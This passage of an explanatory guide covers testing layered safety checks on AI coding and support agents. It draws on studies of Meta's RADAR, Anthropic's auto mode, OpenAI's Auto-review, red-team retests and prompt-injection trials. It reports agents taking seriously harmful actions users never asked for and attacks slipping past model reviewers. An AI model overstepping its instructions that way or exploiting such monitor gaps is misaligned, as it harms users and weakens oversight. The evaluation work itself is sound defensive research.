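Ji and colleagues say their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose hard cases. Their study dates from April, before several changes to the product. The study is still a reason not to test a reviewer alone, because a test of the reviewer's verdicts would have left out every action that was never sent to it.

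Harmless test examples need to be chosen as carefully as harmful ones. A random sample of ordinary traffic shows how much friction the checks cause, but most of it is so plainly harmless that even a crude check will pass it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a "safe twin" for each of its 102 dangerous tasks, with the same request and the same command, but the program that the command runs is harmless. A check that blocks a twin has therefore raised a false alarm, and a check that blocks both tasks in a pair hasn't told them apart.

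For the support agent, one member of a pair could be the stranger's request for a customer's file. The other could have the same wording and address, but the customer has confirmed by phone that the sender is their new accountant. The employee who makes the call can tell the two requests apart, which the address rule alone can't do.

Two people should label each case without seeing the other's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. Some of the cases should stay hidden from whoever tunes the checks, or the test will measure how closely the checks have been fitted to the test set.

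### Removing one check at a time

With the set ready, the company can work through these steps:

1. Fix the versions and settings of the agent and of every check, and write them down.
2. Run every action through the full set. Let each check give its verdict even if an earlier one has already objected, and record the verdict, the time taken and the cost.
3. Leave out one check's verdicts at a time and count what would have got through.
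4. Switch off the checks whose value is in doubt and rerun whole tasks, since agents and people may behave differently without them.

The record in the second step must distinguish an approval from a review that never finished. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a cancelled review could still count as completed. Model reviewers can also give different verdicts on the same case, so it helps to run a sample of cases more than once. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) measures this as a flip rate, the share of repeated reviews in which the verdict changes.

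Suppose the company tests its address rule and two model reviewers on 200 harmful actions and 2,000 harmless ones. It holds an action if any of the three flags it.

| Checks in place | Harmful actions missed, of 200 | Harmless actions flagged, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 12 | 90 |
| Without the address rule | 38 | 80 |
| Without the first reviewer | 16 | 70 |
| Without the second reviewer | 14 | 60 |
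| Without either reviewer | 90 | 10 |

On its own, the address rule misses 90 of the 200, while the reviewers miss 44 and 48. Someone who compared those figures would drop the rule, yet it has by far the most new coverage, 26 actions. (Yang's tests of rules and model judges likewise found that a check's own accuracy doesn't predict what it adds.)

The last row shows that removing both reviewers would make the company miss 78 more harmful actions, not the six it would expect from adding their separate results. Each reviewer looks almost dispensable when only that one is removed, because the other catches most of the same harmful actions. After removing any check, the company therefore has to repeat the test before removing another.

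These counts come from a set in which one action in 11 is harmful. Real traffic has far fewer harmful actions, so the company has to convert them. If 10 of every 10,000 real actions are harmful, as in the earlier three-signal example, each check adds roughly this much:

| Check | Extra harmful actions caught per 10,000 | Extra false alarms per 10,000 | False alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
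| Address rule | 1.3 | 50 | 38 |
| First reviewer | 0.2 | 100 | 500 |
| Second reviewer | 0.1 | 150 | 1,500 |

At two minutes a case, 1,500 false alarms take 50 hours. The second reviewer is worth having if the harm it catches would cost more, on average, than 50 hours of staff time. But the 50-hour estimate is based on two actions out of 200, and its 95% interval runs from about 14 hours to about 400, so the company would want more test cases if the decision is close.

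### Testing people in their ordinary queue

Software checks can be tested by replaying their stored verdicts, but an employee's verdict depends on what else is in the queue. Test cases should arrive among real ones, on the usual screen, with the usual deadline and about as rarely as real harmful actions. Staff can know that tests take place without knowing which cases are tests. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers used a similar design, with one dangerous prompt planted in each session.

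In the invented example, the full set of checks sends the employee about 460 cases for every 10,000 actions, 9.4 of them harmful. Without the second reviewer, the employee would get about 310 cases, 9.3 of them harmful. If the extra 150 cases lower the employee's catch rate from 50% to 49%, the company stops slightly more harm without the second reviewer.

A decline this small can't realistically be detected directly. About 100 planted cases measure a catch rate only to within ten percentage points. The company can still switch the reviewer on or off at random each week, which will reveal a large effect. If the effect is too small to measure, the company shouldn't assume that a check with this little new coverage helps.

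Workarounds can cancel a check's benefit just as easily. In the example, the second reviewer lowers the joint miss rate from 7% to 6%. If its delays push slightly more than 1% of harmful actions into a mode with no checks, the overall miss rate returns to 7%. So the company should count new standing permissions, sessions that run without checks, and work that moves to other tools. OpenAI tracks some of this for Auto-review, including added delay, user overrides and the commands it flags most often.

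### Switching checks off in six coding agents

Zhu and colleagues ran something close to a removal test on real products. They ran 2,500 trials, with the same model in every agent, and switched individual safeguards on and off. The percentages below show how many of the attackers' intended effects occurred and how many of the users' requirements the agents met.

| Safeguard | Attack effects, off → on | Requirements met, off → on |
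|---|---|---|
| No network access beyond approved sites | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Filter for planted instructions (one product) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Each safeguard was tested on its own tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the safeguards. They do show how much a safeguard harms legitimate work that needs the same capability as the attack. Almost every requirement that went unmet because of network isolation involved a connection that the task needed. The list of forbidden commands instead improved the work, because some of the attacks would have spoiled the results the user wanted.

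The averages also hide large differences between products. Limiting which files the agent could change cut attack effects from 100% to zero in Codex but left them at 97.5% in Claude Code. When Zhu and colleagues connected one stand-in reviewer, a Qwen model, to the approval requests of all six products, attack effects ranged from zero in Qwen Code to 81.7% in Codex. Because the reviewer was the same, much of the difference probably comes from which actions each product sends for approval. A company can't assume that a check's result in one product holds in another.

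### Meta's RADAR

The largest published record of layered checks in daily use comes from Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, May 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides whether a code change can go live without a human reviewer. Meta built it because AI tools were adding code faster than people could review it. Changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and the share that somebody reviewed within 24 hours fell.

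A change first has to qualify. RADAR excludes code subject to financial-reporting rules, for instance. Meta's code-writing agent, RACER, works from preset prompts for particular kinds of change, and each prompt needs a 60-day record without a production incident. Three checks follow for most AI-written changes:

- fixed rules about the files, the source and the state of the change
- a risk score from a machine-learning model that predicts whether the change will cause an incident
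- an AI reviewer that reads the code and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that every part of it is safe

If any check fails, the change goes to a human. This is the "any signal" rule from the section on combining signals, and it suits Meta because a false alarm only leads to an ordinary review. Approved changes from automated sources wait for a set time before they go live, so a person can still reject them. Meta doesn't review some mechanical edits individually because it has approved the whole transformation in advance.

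RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them live. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and production incidents occurred at one fiftieth of the rate. RADAR's rates count all the changes it reviewed, including those it didn't put live. If every reversal and incident came from the 331,720 live changes, the ratios for those changes would be about a half and one thirty-first.

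RADAR's one-to-fifty incident ratio could arise from sorting alone, even if reviewers never stopped anything, because RADAR picks the changes that were least likely to cause an incident. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes by score can catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes then cause incidents at more than 13 times the rate of the rest, before any review. RADAR often selects more strictly, taking only the safest half, fifth or twentieth by score, depending on the source. The ratio therefore doesn't show that RADAR prevents 49 of every 50 incidents.

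Adams and colleagues say their result is "not a causal estimate". They also relaxed the risk threshold for some changes, from the safest quarter to the safest half, and report no loss of safety. But they don't give separate incident rates for before and after, and other parts of the system were changing too. Their headline speed result is that the median time to close a change fell by over 330%. A duration can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

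The record does support the more modest claim that RADAR can find a large group of changes that rarely cause trouble. To find out whether human review would make that group even safer, Meta could send a random sample of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers. Because the sample is random, any difference in how often the two groups are later reversed would measure the effect of human review. The company with the support agent could do the same with replies that its model reviewer approves.

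### Anthropic's production comparison

Anthropic compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with those that used auto mode. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manual approval sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

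The percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind the pipeline flagged, and the comparison could depend on those numbers. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. There would then be 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage.

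Users also chose their mode, and some choose manual approval for their most dangerous work. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends personal review for that work. The manual group would then have more potential for serious damage, regardless of who reviewed the actions. Users' choices could also bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because people give auto mode longer tasks, which have more chances for something to go wrong in each session.

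The grading could also favour auto mode, because a model scored how severe each action was and how clearly the user had asked for it. The harmful actions left in auto mode sessions are the ones its reviewer let through, often because it treated a vague sentence as consent. The grading model may well make the same mistake and record no harm, which would make the harm figure too low for auto mode but not for manual mode. Human graders who don't know which mode a session used could check a sample for this.

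These problems make the comparison a weak estimate of how much harm auto mode prevents. They don't show that auto mode is worse than manual approval, though, and the result agrees with the tester study, where Anthropic controlled which commands people saw.

### The Apollo Research retest

Apollo Research attacked auto mode for two weeks, partly by inserting failures of differing severity into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic changed the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

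On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks are better evidence because Anthropic had been able to work on the shared ones. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new version would miss just under 8% of them.

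This is good practice for any company that repairs a check. The 2% matters because a repair can break something that used to work, and a total alone would hide that. Anthropic doesn't report whether false alarms rose in the same retest, and a reviewer can catch more attacks just by blocking more actions of every kind. Anthropic also cautions that Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so 7% isn't the miss rate on ordinary traffic.

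### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. Trajectory Labs tested each product with its approval system on and with its permission checks off.

| Agent | Checks off | Approval system on |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% (137 of 720) | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| Claude Code, average of three models | 0.09% (about 2 of 2,160) | 0% (0 of 2,160) |

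In Codex, 95 fewer attacks succeeded in Auto-review mode than in Full Access mode. OpenAI's reviewer may not account for the whole difference, because Full Access mode removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer. Separating their effects would require a third run with the sandbox on and the reviewer off.

The result for Claude Code has attracted more attention but is weaker evidence about the added check. With permission checks off, about two of 2,160 attack attempts succeeded across the three models. If auto mode had done nothing, the second round would still have had roughly a 13% chance of no successful attacks. The models resisted these attacks by themselves, perhaps because the testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* found a similar pattern on a small scale. Its gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps, but agents without a gate had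 crossed a boundary in only 4 of 60 runs. Both tests needed runs without the check to show that most of the good behaviour would have happened anyway.

Zero successes also doesn't mean a zero success rate. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, and for large n the answer is close to

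upper bound = 3 ÷ n

For one Claude model's 720 attempts, this bound is about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario aren't ten independent attacks, since a model that resists a trick once will probably resist it again. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound is about 4%. The right bound is somewhere between the two, depending on how much results vary between runs of the same scenario.

Even the 4% applies only to attacks like those in the test. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says that within weeks an outside researcher reported attacks that got past auto mode in most of a few trials. A company can use the same formula to plan its own test. It needs about 300 independent harmful cases, with no misses, to claim a joint miss rate below 1%.

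### OpenAI's figures for Auto-review, and outside tests

OpenAI tested its reviewer mostly on invented cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. It reports catch rates of 90.3% for overreaching actions and 99.3% for planted instructions, as noted earlier, and 96.1% on the hard version of the MonitoringBench benchmark.

The benchmark figure uses an easier standard, since it counts a whole run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it. A reviewer that missed half of all harmful steps could still score about 97% on runs with five such steps, if its misses were independent. A run would also count as caught if the reviewer mistakenly rejected a harmless step. Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases behind any of these percentages, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate confidence intervals for them. It is also unclear whether invented cases are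 as hard as real ones.

OpenAI used real traffic to measure usability. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The 0.9% it denied is probably close to its false-alarm rate, although users may have been wrong to approve some of those requests. That rate isn't comparable with auto mode's 0.4%, because Codex sends Auto-review only the few actions that leave the sandbox. Auto-review denies about 0.07% of all actions.

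Independent tests of either product are still scarce, and most replace part of it. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode inside the official Claude Code program, but with an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a GLM model as the agent. They used 682 tasks in which carelessly following the request would do damage. With six existing approval systems, including auto mode, between 14.8% and 21.2% of runs ended in harm, compared with 6.7% for their own system, Caper. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows a model reviewer what the command did, and undoes the effects if the reviewer objects. On the tasks with twins, 7.8% of Caper's runs ended in harm and it blocked 1.0% of the twins, whereas reviewers that read only the text tended to block both members of a pair.

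Wu and colleagues designed both the winning system and one of the two benchmarks, so someone else needs to repeat their result. The main outside evidence on Auto-review as OpenAI ships it is the Trajectory Labs test, which a competitor paid for, and OpenAI released a new version shortly afterwards. A company that depends on either product has good reason to test it on its own agents' actions.

### Keeping, changing or removing a check

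The company should set its standards before it sees the results, since almost any check can look worthwhile afterwards to the people who installed it.

| What the test finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| It catches harm that nothing else catches, for less than the harm would cost | Keep it |
| Its new coverage is all in one category, but its false alarms are everywhere | Run it only in that category |
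| It flags the right actions, but people approve them anyway | Change what the reviewer sees, or who reviews |
| Users or agents get the same result by another route | Move the check closer to the effect, and open a safe route for legitimate work |
| It adds almost nothing in a large test, and another check covers what it catches | Remove it in stages |

In the invented example, suppose both of the second reviewer's unique catches were releases of customer files, which are high-stakes actions. If high-stakes actions make up 5% of traffic and are no more likely than other actions to trigger false alarms, running the second reviewer only on them would cut its false alarms from 150 to about 8 per 10,000 actions and still catch both releases.

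To remove a check in stages, a company first keeps it running for a few weeks without enforcing its verdicts. If the check would have stopped a harmful action that got through, the company can start enforcing its verdicts again the same day. This method isn't suitable where a single miss would be a disaster.

Hard blocks need a different standard. A rule against publishing the company's passwords may catch nothing in any test because the agent never tries to publish them, so the tests can't show how much coverage the rule adds. A count of zero is no reason to delete a rule that takes almost no effort to keep. The company only has to confirm that the block still works by testing it with a fake password.

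### Testing again after a change

Test results go out of date quickly. Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code in July. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the product had reached 2.1.322 by 12 November, and auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Scripted runs still started in manual mode, so a company that tests in interactive sessions and deploys by script could be testing a configuration it doesn't use.

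The versions should stay fixed during a test. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, kept Claude Code at version 2.1.206, with one exception. A new model did not work with that version, so the benchmark's developers allowed a later release for that model alone and recorded the change.

Afterwards, any of these changes is a reason to test again:

- a new model in the agent or in a reviewer, even from the same developer
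- a new tool, permission or trusted destination
- a new version of the product, or a change in its default settings
- different reviewers, or a much longer queue
- an incident or near miss that the set should have caught

Zhu and colleagues recommend repeating tests after changes to permissions or to how an agent's tools connect. Apollo Research also recommends testing with new attacks when the models become riskier, even if the checks haven't changed.

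Repeating the full test for every small update would cost too much. Instead, software can run a smaller test overnight after each change, using perhaps 50 harmful actions that the checks have caught before and a similar safe version of each. If a harmful action now gets through, someone should rerun it a few times, because model reviewers sometimes give a different verdict for no visible reason. If it keeps getting through, the company should hold the change until it has repeated the full test.
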